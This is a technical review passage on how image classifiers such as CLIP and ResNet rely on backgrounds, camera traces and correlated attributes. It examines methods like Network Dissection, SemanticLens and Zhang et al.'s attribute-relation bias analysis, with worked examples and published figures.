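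In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal they kept one background on which a CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones. The CLIP model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

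| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet CNN, 2012) | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet CNN) | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L (newer ImageNet CNN) | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet transformer) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the model used to choose the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's version | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
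| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on carefully filtered data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, and so did those trained on better-filtered data. Adding more data didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the spurious features in this dataset, but they chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, which biases the comparison against CLIP.

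*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do. Its set of misleading images favours CLIP because it includes 50 known cases from Neuhaus and colleagues, who had looked for images that fool ImageNet classifiers. A model looks robust when the test contains another model's shortcuts. CLIP also has many shortcuts of its own. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that one CLIP version's accuracy on baby pacifiers drops by 69.1% when there is no baby in the picture.

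A second problem with CounterAnimal is that its two halves may differ in more than background. A polar bear on grass may also be further away or in an odd pose. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by masking out the background in both halves, which should have eliminated the accuracy drop if the background caused all of it. For a large CLIP model, the drop only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so the photographs with unusual backgrounds seem to be harder for other reasons too.

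Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They hid one region of an image at a time from CLIP, measured how much the image's match with the predicted label weakened, and checked whether the most important regions lay on the object or the background. By this measure, the background accounted for only about 7% of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal and 9% on ImageNet. Far more often, CLIP relied on the animal but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. These percentages exclude correct predictions that relied on the background, such as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel from the water around it.

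Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The background caused only 15.6% of the errors. When they also shrank the object, that share roughly doubled for most of the 18 models they tested, and it stayed around 30% for some of the largest. The surroundings probably matter more in this case because a small object gives the model less information.

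The available numbers for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words, are dated. Wang and colleagues tested two models from 2023 on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers instead of 1,000. Accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% for MiniGPT-4 and from 40.1% to 30.1% for LLaVA 1.5. These drops are smaller than those of many CLIP models, but both models did poorly even on the easy backgrounds. Today's multimodal models are far more capable, so these results are a poor basis for estimating how much they rely on backgrounds. Li mentions a newer benchmark, ORIC (2026), which tests such models with questions about photographs whose objects don't fit their settings.

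### What a pasted object can show

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background leaves the object unchanged, so if a classifier's answer changes, the cause must be the new background or the pasting itself. To test for an effect of pasting, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and counted how many of 800 answers were correct before and after. Li excluded any classifier whose count changed by more than eight. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so even careful pasting can affect accuracy.

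It is harder to tell why a background hurts. Li also placed the objects on plain grey, and no background reliably gave higher accuracy than grey did. Airplanes did about 51 points worse on buildings than on grey, which sounds like a network missing its sky. But they also did about 5 points worse on sky than on grey. If these classifiers depended on sky to recognise an airplane, one would expect sky to help. Perhaps a building is simply cluttered, or suggests buses and cars. Nor is the pairing especially strange, since 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection contain a building. (Only 2% of the truck photographs contain the sea.)

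The background gap is similarly ambiguous. It would be 10 points if the right background raised accuracy by 10, if the wrong one lowered it by 10, or if each accounted for 5. When people say a network recognises cows by their grass, they usually mean only that the right background helps.

Image-editing models avoid visible seams, but they may redraw part of the object along with the background. Real photographs have neither seams nor redrawn objects, but they differ from one another in more than the background. Masking the background of real photographs, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, seems a sensible compromise because it estimates how much of a drop in performance the background can explain.

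None of these tests can show which units inside the network are responsible. A drop of 10 points could come from one unit that responds strongly to grass or from 50 that respond weakly. If the cow's own features outweigh the grass, the prediction stays the same and the test doesn't detect the units that respond to grass.

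## How can one tell whether a unit fires on the object or its surroundings?

Changing the background shows how much a whole network depends on it. To find which units encode the background, one can start with each unit's activation map, which shows where in a photograph the unit responds. If a unit in a duck classifier responds to the water in every photograph and never to the duck, it probably encodes background.

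### The basic check

The check needs photographs with object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. It has four steps:

1. Run the photographs through the network and save the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Choose a threshold, and count the unit as firing wherever its activation is higher.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph. ResNet-50's last maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide.
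4. Compare the area where the unit fires with the object mask.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned these steps into a standard method in *Network Dissection*. To find out what each unit responds to, they compared its firing with masks for more than a thousand concepts. The masks came from Broden, a collection they assembled from five sets of labelled images. It covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

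They set the threshold separately for each unit, at the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. On a 7 by 7 map, that is an average of a quarter of a cell per photograph, so the unit doesn't fire at all in at least three-quarters of the photographs. They then scored each pair of unit and concept by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

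Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels where unit $k$ fires in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The IoU is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit gets the concept with the highest IoU as its label, and counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit labelled "grass" raises a network's score for "cow", it may be encoding the background instead of the cow.

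Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, people had been able to interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

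The researchers then replaced the last layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual units therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do, which is a good reason to inspect units individually.

### A worked example

Suppose a duck covers 12 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 map, and a unit fires on 10 cells, of which 2 lie on the duck. In this sketch, D marks the duck, F marks cells outside the duck where the unit fires, and B marks cells where both are true:

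```
. . . . . . .
. . D D D . .
. . D D D . .
. . D D D . .
. . D B B . .
. F F F F F .
. . F F F . .
```

The in-object share is the fraction of the unit's firing that lies on the object, here 2/10, or 20%. The other 80% lies on the background, but the background covers 37 of the 49 cells, so a unit that fired at random would average 76% of its firing there and 24% on the duck. If you scattered 10 cells over this grid at random, two or fewer would land on the duck about 53% of the time. This photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the unit encodes background, even though the unit appears to respond to water in the sketch. A gap between 20% and 24% suggests a background unit only if it persists over many photographs.

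The IoU is 2/(12 + 10 − 2) = 0.10 with the duck and 8/(37 + 10 − 8) ≈ 0.21 with the background. If a unit had these scores over a whole collection, it would count as a detector of both ducks and background under the 0.04 rule.

Comparing this unit with three others on the same grid shows what goes wrong:

| Unit | In-object share (24% expected by area) | IoU with duck | IoU with background |
|---|---|---|---|
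| The unit above | 20% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Fires on 4 cells of water | 0% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fires on 4 cells of the duck | 100% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fires on all 49 cells | 24% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The pure water unit has a lower IoU with the background than the ambiguous unit, and the unit that fires everywhere has by far the highest. IoU penalises the water unit for all the background it doesn't cover, including areas such as sky that contain no water. Comparing the in-object share with the object's share of the area ranks the units sensibly.

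The strict threshold makes the problem worse. If a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 25% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/25 = 0.02, even if all the firing lies on the concept. This is half the IoU required to count as a detector. Backgrounds are often this large, so a low IoU with "background" does not rule out that a unit encodes it.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. They checked whether each score fell when they randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels or added as many wrong ones. IoU was one of only five that passed both tests. The fraction of firing that lies on the concept, which they call recall, never fell when they added wrong labels. In their example, a unit that fires only for pets gets perfect recall for both "pet" and "animal".

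"Background" is an extremely broad label, so almost any unit will have a high share of its firing there, and the area baseline corrects for that. The corrected share is better than IoU for telling whether a unit fires inside or outside the object's outline, though IoU is better for naming what the unit responds to.

### What a highlighted cell can hide

Bau and colleagues placed each value at the centre of its receptive field. This is a reasonable guess, but receptive fields are too wide for it to show which pixels produced the value. In the sketch, both B cells are at the bottom edge of the duck, so the water just below could have produced their values.

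The reverse mistake is more serious, because a unit can fire on an animal and still depend on the animal's surroundings. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a unit in a ResNet-50 that responds to long fur and helps the network recognise oxen. They traced its inputs to the layer below, found that it relied on grass, and concluded that it encodes long-furred animals on green grass. A location check would probably have classed it as an object unit.

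One can hide everything except the object and see whether the unit still responds. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, propose a measure of this kind that compares a unit's activations on the full image with those on an image where only the labelled concept is visible.

### The activations below the threshold

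Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

Many CNNs average each activation map over all its positions before computing the class scores, so weak activation across a large background can contribute more than strong activation on a small object. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on each of four duck cells and 1 on each of 40 water cells. The duck adds 20 to the total and the water adds 40. The in-object share is 100% if we count only cells above a threshold of 2, but it falls to 33% if we weight every cell by its activation, which better reflects what reaches the class score.

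La Rosa and colleagues divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and look for the combination of concepts that best matches each range. They found that changing the threshold changes the kind of label a unit gets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that applies the same algorithm, reports that some ranges often match colours and background concepts, such as "sky or blue".

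Most units got the same few labels, but so did units in networks with random weights, so the labels probably don't reflect anything the network learned. The thesis therefore advises against concluding that networks are full of hidden sky units. It also found that hiding the strongest activations changed predictions about as much as hiding other ranges did, so weak activations evidently affect predictions even where their labels are uninformative.

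### When the right name is missing

A unit can match a concept only if somebody has labelled that concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it responds to something Broden doesn't include. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a unit that seems to respond to shops or shop windows. The paper's image collection had no such label, so the best match was "trade name, brand name", with an IoU of 0.093.

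Their solution lets users type in any list of concepts, which a separate model then finds and outlines in the photographs. When they added the missing shop concepts, the IoU rose. They also probed a bird classifier with a general collection of scenes, which didn't suit the network. This produced units labelled "pool table" and "car". The pool-table unit had an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off, although pool tables have nothing to do with classifying birds.

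With a simple object mask, one can see that a unit fires on the background without naming what is there. But the mask misses spurious features on the object itself, such as graffiti on freight cars.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units have no single best name. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, describe one that fires on bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and more, which a person would probably call a sports-field unit. Its IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as they allowed longer combinations of concepts.

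IoU is almost always higher for longer descriptions. In one network, combinations of three concepts scored higher than single concepts for 99.8% of units. The researchers suggest also measuring how consistently a unit fires when a concept is present. On this measure, the single concept scored higher for 56% of the same units.

Averages can also make a mixed unit look like an object unit. If half of a unit's firing is on dogs' faces and half is on grass, its in-object share for dogs is 50%, which may be well above the area baseline. It helps to calculate the share separately for each class and to look at how it varies between photographs.

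### Are there any "object detectors"?

Some researchers doubt that hidden units should be given names at all. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at a unit in AlexNet that appeared to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But these were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images the network had classified correctly, and another 72 of those didn't activate the unit at all. At the lower activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold did not show monarchs.

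That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because monarchs made up only about one in 580 of the images, and even a very good detector would produce more false alarms than hits. A unit that fired for every monarch and for 1% of the other images would still be wrong 85% of the time it fired. The 5% is stronger evidence against the unit being a monarch detector, because the rarity of monarchs doesn't explain why the unit responds strongly to so few of them.

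Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three newer networks. None met an earlier standard for object detectors, which requires at least three-quarters of a unit's top images to show the object. They conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with a class. If so, we should be equally suspicious of a "water detector", because its top images may all show water while most of its activity comes from something else.

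Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises Network Dissection on similar grounds. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of only about 0.3, and as many as 37 units in one network match "airplane". The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. If the unit's firing and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of less than 8% of that area is enough to pass. Freiesleben's main objection is that overlap doesn't show what a unit does in the network, and that finding this out requires switching the unit off or changing its activation.

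These criticisms seem right about the units' names, but they weaken the simpler claim that a unit fires mostly outside the object less. That claim can be true even if the unit misses some water or also fires on other things.

### Automatic labelling

Inspecting thousands of units by hand is slow. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues developed, automates much of the work. For each unit, it collects the images that activate the unit most and crops them to the parts that contributed to the activation. A CLIP-type model then converts the crops into lists of numbers, which the tool averages. The tool labels the unit with the text whose own list is most similar to this average. A user can also type "watermark" and get the units that match best. Dreyer and colleagues note that researchers had previously found watermark units more or less by chance.

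The researchers inspected by hand the units that contributed to "ox" but matched none of their prepared labels. Some of these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which all often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. When they generated images with an Indian person, a cart and palm trees but no ox, the network put "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time.

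For all 26 other ImageNet classes checked, the network used some spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". A network trained to detect skin cancer had units for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin.

SemanticLens has some of the same weaknesses as Network Dissection. It uses only the strongest activations, and the user still has to think of the right labels or inspect whatever those labels don't cover. It also relies on a CLIP-type model, and such models have shortcuts of their own.

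*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) is a newer tool that doesn't need a complete list of labels. A language model proposes a concept, and an image generator produces five pictures of it. The tool measures how strongly the pictures activate the unit and gives the result to the language model, which proposes a better concept. After ten rounds, a last step tries a broader concept based on the best ones. For one unit, the label went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the last step suggested "physical exercise". On average, about 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined lists.

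In ResNet-50, images of the concept LINE chose for a unit activated that unit more than control images did 97% of the time. But the average correlation between a unit's activation and another model's rating of how well an image matched the unit's label was only about 0.08. For the older methods, it was 0.03 to 0.07. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated images favour labels that are too specific, which may explain part of the difference between the 97% result and the low correlation. LINE's labels are therefore useful for identifying something that can activate a unit, but they don't reliably describe everything that does.

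### Shortcuts with no location

All these methods assume that a spurious feature is in a particular part of the image, but the traces left by cameras and image compression can be spread across the whole photograph. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers. They covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. A simple classifier could still use the encoders' output to identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance. For every encoder trained on captioned images, it was right more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers.

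Stojnić and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2026 follow-up study. People photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers trained networks on three subsets of this collection. The link between subject and camera settings was natural in one subset, weaker in another and stronger in the third. The stronger the link, the more the camera interfered with recognising the subject.

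They also measured how easily an image's compression settings could be recovered from each stage of a ResNet-50. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the settings were easy to recover from the early layers and harder to recover from the deeper ones. When they artificially tied compression settings to classes, the settings became easier to recover with depth. Early units that respond to compression are therefore unremarkable, but strong traces of it in the last layers are a reason to suspect a shortcut.

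A unit that follows the camera might respond equally across the whole photograph. Its in-object share would then match the object's share of the area, just like that of a unit with no preference for object or background. The area baseline would give no warning. (Neither study examined individual units, so it isn't clear whether networks have "camera units" or spread the information over many units.)

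Generated images don't solve this problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings, and the networks still became sensitive to compression. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. If so, a tool like LINE could name a unit after a visible subject when the unit is responding to an invisible trace.

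A better test is to photograph the same scene with two different cameras. Ramos and colleagues took 730 such pairs of photographs, using a smartphone and an older digital camera. They used the pairs to test whole encoders, but one could also compare a single unit's activations within each pair. If the activations consistently differ in the same direction, the unit is responding to the camera, wherever in the photograph it fires.

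## Can relations between learned attributes expose a bias that the test set shares?

Some image networks predict attributes, such as whether the person in a photograph is smiling or has black hair. Attribute datasets usually lack masks, so it is hard to check which parts of the image such a network relies on, and a test set from the same source may share the training data's bias. But people already know how some attributes relate, for instance that black hair has nothing to do with smiling. If a network uses nearly the same evidence for both, it has probably learned at least one of them badly.

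*Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2018) presents a method based on this idea. The method requires the network, its training images and a list of human judgements about which attributes go together, but no test images.

### From activations to a relation

Let $x$ be the activations of one convolutional layer on one image, written as a long list with an entry for every channel at every position. The later layers are mostly linear, apart from ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. For any single image, the network's score for attribute $i$ is therefore roughly a weighted sum of these activations:

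$$Y_i \approx (\rho_i \circ \nu_i)^\top x + \beta_i$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small increase in each activation, and $\beta_i$ is a constant. The mask $\rho_i$ is a list of zeros and ones that keeps a few activations and drops the rest, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gradient differs from image to image, but the mask is the same for all of them. A greedy search chooses the mask that minimises

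$$E\left[(\hat{Y}_i - Y_i)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \rho_i \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{Y}_i$ is the approximate score. The first term penalises differences from the network's real score, and the second adds a cost $\lambda$ for every activation the mask keeps.

The masked gradient $v_i = \rho_i \circ \nu_i$ is the attribute's weight vector for that image. To compare two attributes, the method takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

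$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i^\top v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

The cosine is near 1 if the same activations raise both scores, near −1 if the activations that raise one score lower the other, and near 0 if the two scores depend on different activations.

Computing this for every training image that shows at least one of the two attributes gives a distribution, $Q$. To judge whether $Q$ is suspicious, people label pairs of attributes as, for example, "not related" or "probably positive". For each label, the method takes all the pairs that have it and fits a normal distribution, $P$, to their cosines. It then measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

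$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \int_{-1}^{1} P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} \, dz$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it is large if $Q$ gives little probability to values that are common under $P$. Suppose that cosines for "not related" pairs are close to zero 80% of the time, clearly positive 10% and clearly negative 10%, and that the figures for smiling and black hair are 20%, 75% and 5%. The divergence is then $0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.75} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.98$. An attribute's overall bias score is its average divergence over all the pairs that people have labelled.

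### An example with three regions

Imagine that a face has only three regions, and that each weight vector lists the weights for mouth, eyes and hair, in that order. A network has learned (0.2, 0.9, 0) for smiling and (0, 0.8, 0.3) for black hair. The cosine is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.85} \times \sqrt{0.73}} = \frac{0.72}{0.788} \approx 0.91$$

People say that the two attributes are unrelated, but this network detects both mainly from the eyes. Two other cases help to show what the cosine can detect:

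| Smiling (mouth, eyes, hair) | Black hair (mouth, eyes, hair) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the network has learned both attributes sensibly. In the third, its weights for smiling are as bad as in the first, but the cosine is low because the network detects black hair from the hair. The method can catch the bad weights only by comparing them with those for another attribute that the network detects from the eyes. A set of 40 face attributes probably includes one, but for a classifier that recognises ducks by the water around them, the method would need a second output that also depends on water.

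We also can't tell from the cosine of 0.91 which attribute was learned badly. Averaging over pairs helps, since a badly learned attribute is likely to clash with several others.

### Blind spots and failure modes

Zhang and colleagues sort the high-divergence pairs into two kinds. Let $m$ be a pair's mean cosine over the images, and $\mu$ the mean for pairs with the same human label. Both kinds require $|m - \mu| > 0.2$, so the pair must be far from the norm for its label.

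If $|m| < 0.2$, the pair is a blind spot, meaning that people expect a relation that the network has hardly learned. For example, people expect a negative relation between having a fringe and wearing a hat, presumably because hats cover fringes, but the researchers' face network didn't encode it.

If $|m| > 0.2$, the network has learned a relation that conflicts with the human label, and the method predicts a failure mode, meaning a combination of attribute values for which the network will misclassify images. If the network wrongly links smiling to black hair, it should struggle with people who have one and not the other. The method picks whichever of these two combinations is rarer in the training set. In CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, 48% of the training images show a smile and 24% show black hair, according to counts in *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and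 colleagues, 2026). If these were independent, 37% of people would be smiling without black hair and 12% would have black hair without smiling, so the failure mode would be unsmiling people with black hair.

### Low error with a biased representation

The researchers trained one AlexNet on cropped CelebA faces, using the dataset's 40 attributes, and another on scenes from the SUN Attribute database, using 24 attributes such as "foliage" and "man-made". For CelebA, they labelled 549 attribute pairs as not related and 48 as probably positive, probably negative or definitely negative. For SUN, they labelled 83 pairs as positive and 63 as negative.

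The face network's average error was 11.1%. Its error was only 8.1% for wearing lipstick and 4.5% for having a double chin, yet both were among the four attributes with the most biased representations.

The double chin result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 4.6% of CelebA's test images have that label and a program that always answered "no" would do about as well as the network. The lipstick result is much better evidence. 52% of the test images have that label, so to get an error of 8.1% the network must have learned something that predicts it. When the researchers covered the mouth on one face and pasted a different mouth onto another, the lipstick score hardly changed. Two of them say in a survey from the same year, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), that a network may identify lipstick from the eyes.

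In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) report that lipstick has a correlation of 0.80 with heavy makeup and −0.79 with the label "male". A network could therefore predict lipstick well on CelebA's test images without using the mouth region.

### Seventy deliberately biased networks

To find out how bias in the data affects bias in the network, Zhang and colleagues picked ten random pairs of attributes from each dataset. For each pair, they removed a fraction $\tau$ of the training images in which one attribute was present and the other absent. At $\tau = 1$, the two attributes always appeared together or not at all. They trained 70 networks, using four levels of bias for CelebA and three for SUN.

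The divergence usually fell as the bias in the data was reduced, which suggests that the method measures something real. But the divergence was not proportional to the bias. A small bias linking heavy makeup with a pointy nose produced a very biased representation, while a small bias linking "male" with an oval face had little effect. So label counts alone are not enough to estimate how biased a network is.

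Unreliable labels complicate these examples. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 faces. They disagreed on pointy noses for 490 faces and on oval faces for 466, about as often as if they had tossed coins. Noise in the nose labels can't be the whole explanation for a network's reliance on makeup, because the labels for oval faces are nearly as unreliable and that pair was robust. Noise may still contribute, much as the model in the earlier worked example relied more on a clear background than on a noisy bird.

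The fully biased networks give the best evidence on whether the method works when the test set shares the bias. At $\tau = 1$, a test set with the same bias would contain no image that separates the two attributes, yet the method found a large divergence.

### Do the failure modes predict mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their networks did badly on the predicted failure modes. For each one, they measured accuracy on test images with one of the two attribute values, then on test images with both. They compared their method with a baseline that used only label counts. For each pair of attributes, the baseline selected the rarest combination of values. It ranked the pairs by label entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the combinations.

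| Failure modes tested | Drop in accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' method (points) | Drop in accuracy, label counts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 25.9 | 10.4 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| SUN, top 40 | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| SUN, top 50 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

For the top five failure modes on CelebA, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 40.2%. The questions are yes-or-no, so this is worse than random guessing, as one would expect if the network relied on a misleading feature.

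On SUN the advantage was only two or three points. One possible reason is that 24 attributes form 276 pairs, so two lists of 40 or 50 may share many pairs. Another is that the mask keeps the same positions in every image. That suits cropped faces, where the mouth is always in about the same place, but trees can be anywhere in a scene.

The baseline may also be too easy to beat. It picks the pairs with the highest entropy, whose images are spread most evenly, which seems an odd way to look for bias. A stronger baseline would measure accuracy directly on every combination of two attributes, which is feasible whenever the test set has enough images of each combination. The method is most useful when the test set has too few, but then nobody can check its predictions this way.

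### What the method takes for granted

People have to supply the relations, and they may be wrong. Three of the five blind spots on CelebA were absent positive relations between "attractive" and earrings, neckties and necklaces. The idea that a necktie makes someone attractive is an opinion that CelebA's annotators may not have shared. Park and He found that neckties belong to a cluster of attributes that includes facial hair and signs of ageing. For faces labelled female, this cluster lowers the odds of the label "attractive" compared with a more youthful cluster. The network may therefore have learned the dataset's labels correctly, even though those labels don't match the relations the researchers supplied.

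Cropping could also explain these blind spots. When Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels against cropped faces, 56% of the positive labels for necklaces were wrong, as were 30% for neckties and 17% for earrings. They suspect that the original annotators saw the uncropped photographs. If Zhang and colleagues' crops also cut off the necklace, the network could predict the label only from the face.

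Labelling pairs becomes laborious as the number of outputs grows. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would form 499,500. Not every pair needs a label, and the researchers argue that a few wrong labels do little harm because each attribute belongs to many pairs.

The method also assumes that the network has learned most pairs well, because the normal cosine is estimated from that same network. If a network detected nearly every attribute from the eyes, a high cosine would be normal for unrelated pairs, and none of them would stand out. The standard for "definitely negative" pairs, such as black hair and blond hair, is based on only nine examples.

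Zhang and colleagues analysed the first convolutional layer, whose maps have the finest resolution. The edges of a smile are in a different place from the edges of hair, so the analysis depends on gradients highlighting the right places. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested this for gradients with respect to pixels. Its images had a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit placed at the top or bottom at random. Only the digit determined the class, but the gradients of a normally trained ResNet-18 highlighted both halves. The researchers call this feature leakage, because the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The gradients of adversarially robust models highlighted only the digit.

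The first layer is only one step from the pixels, so its gradients may leak too. That could make two attributes seem to share evidence when they don't. Cropped faces should be less affected because their parts hardly change position, which is another reason to trust the CelebA results more than the SUN results.

Zhang and colleagues raise the problem of indirect relations. Neckties and moustaches are both directly related to men, so they go together, though neither is evidence of the other in any ordinary sense. Someone who labels the pair "not related" will find a bias in a network that uses moustaches to detect neckties, while someone who labels it "positive" won't. The researchers sensibly suggest leaving out such pairs when neither label is trustworthy, but many shortcuts are relations of this kind.

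### Separating correlated attributes

Newer studies often compare attributes through concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that lead from images without a concept to images with it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed these vectors for CelebA's attributes in two CNNs and found that the cosine similarity between vectors followed how often their labels occurred together. Beards and neckties had similar vectors, for instance. In an image generator, moving a face along the necktie vector could also add a moustache and glasses.

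The overlap between these vectors looks like a biased representation, but it may come from how the vectors are computed. When the researchers added a penalty for overlap, without changing the networks, they obtained vectors that were almost perpendicular and still separated the concepts nearly as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a similar problem with Waterbirds. When they chose comparison images at random, their vectors for the background lined up with the birds instead. They solved this by comparing the same kind of bird on land and on water.

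Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that an audit can assign importance to a feature the network never learned to use, if that feature coincides with the target in the audit images. They trained a CNN to recognise skin cancer on images that never contained a microscope lens artefact, then audited it on images where the artefact increasingly coincided with melanoma. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a layer, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, even though the network couldn't have learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues' vectors should be less vulnerable to this error because they come from the gradient of the network's own score, and a feature that doesn't affect the score should get little weight.

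Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts and the outcome together. It finds the combination of concepts that varies most closely with some combination of a layer's activations, subtracts it, and repeats. It then divides the explained variation among the original concepts, and where two overlap, it assigns the shared part to the stronger one. In the skin cancer test, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact in the last two layers. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, which may indicate that a shortcut is missing from the list.

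ICON was tested on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. It attributed the network's final score mainly to the person's sex, which was correlated with drinking in the data. When the network was retrained on a sample without that correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The relations between attributes had exposed a problem that ordinary accuracy did not show, and the retraining confirmed it. However, when two concepts overlap, ICON gives the shared part to the stronger one by convention. This reduces false alarms, but if a network used both lipstick and heavy makeup, ICON might assign most of the credit to one of them.

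### Comparing what co-occurs with what the model uses

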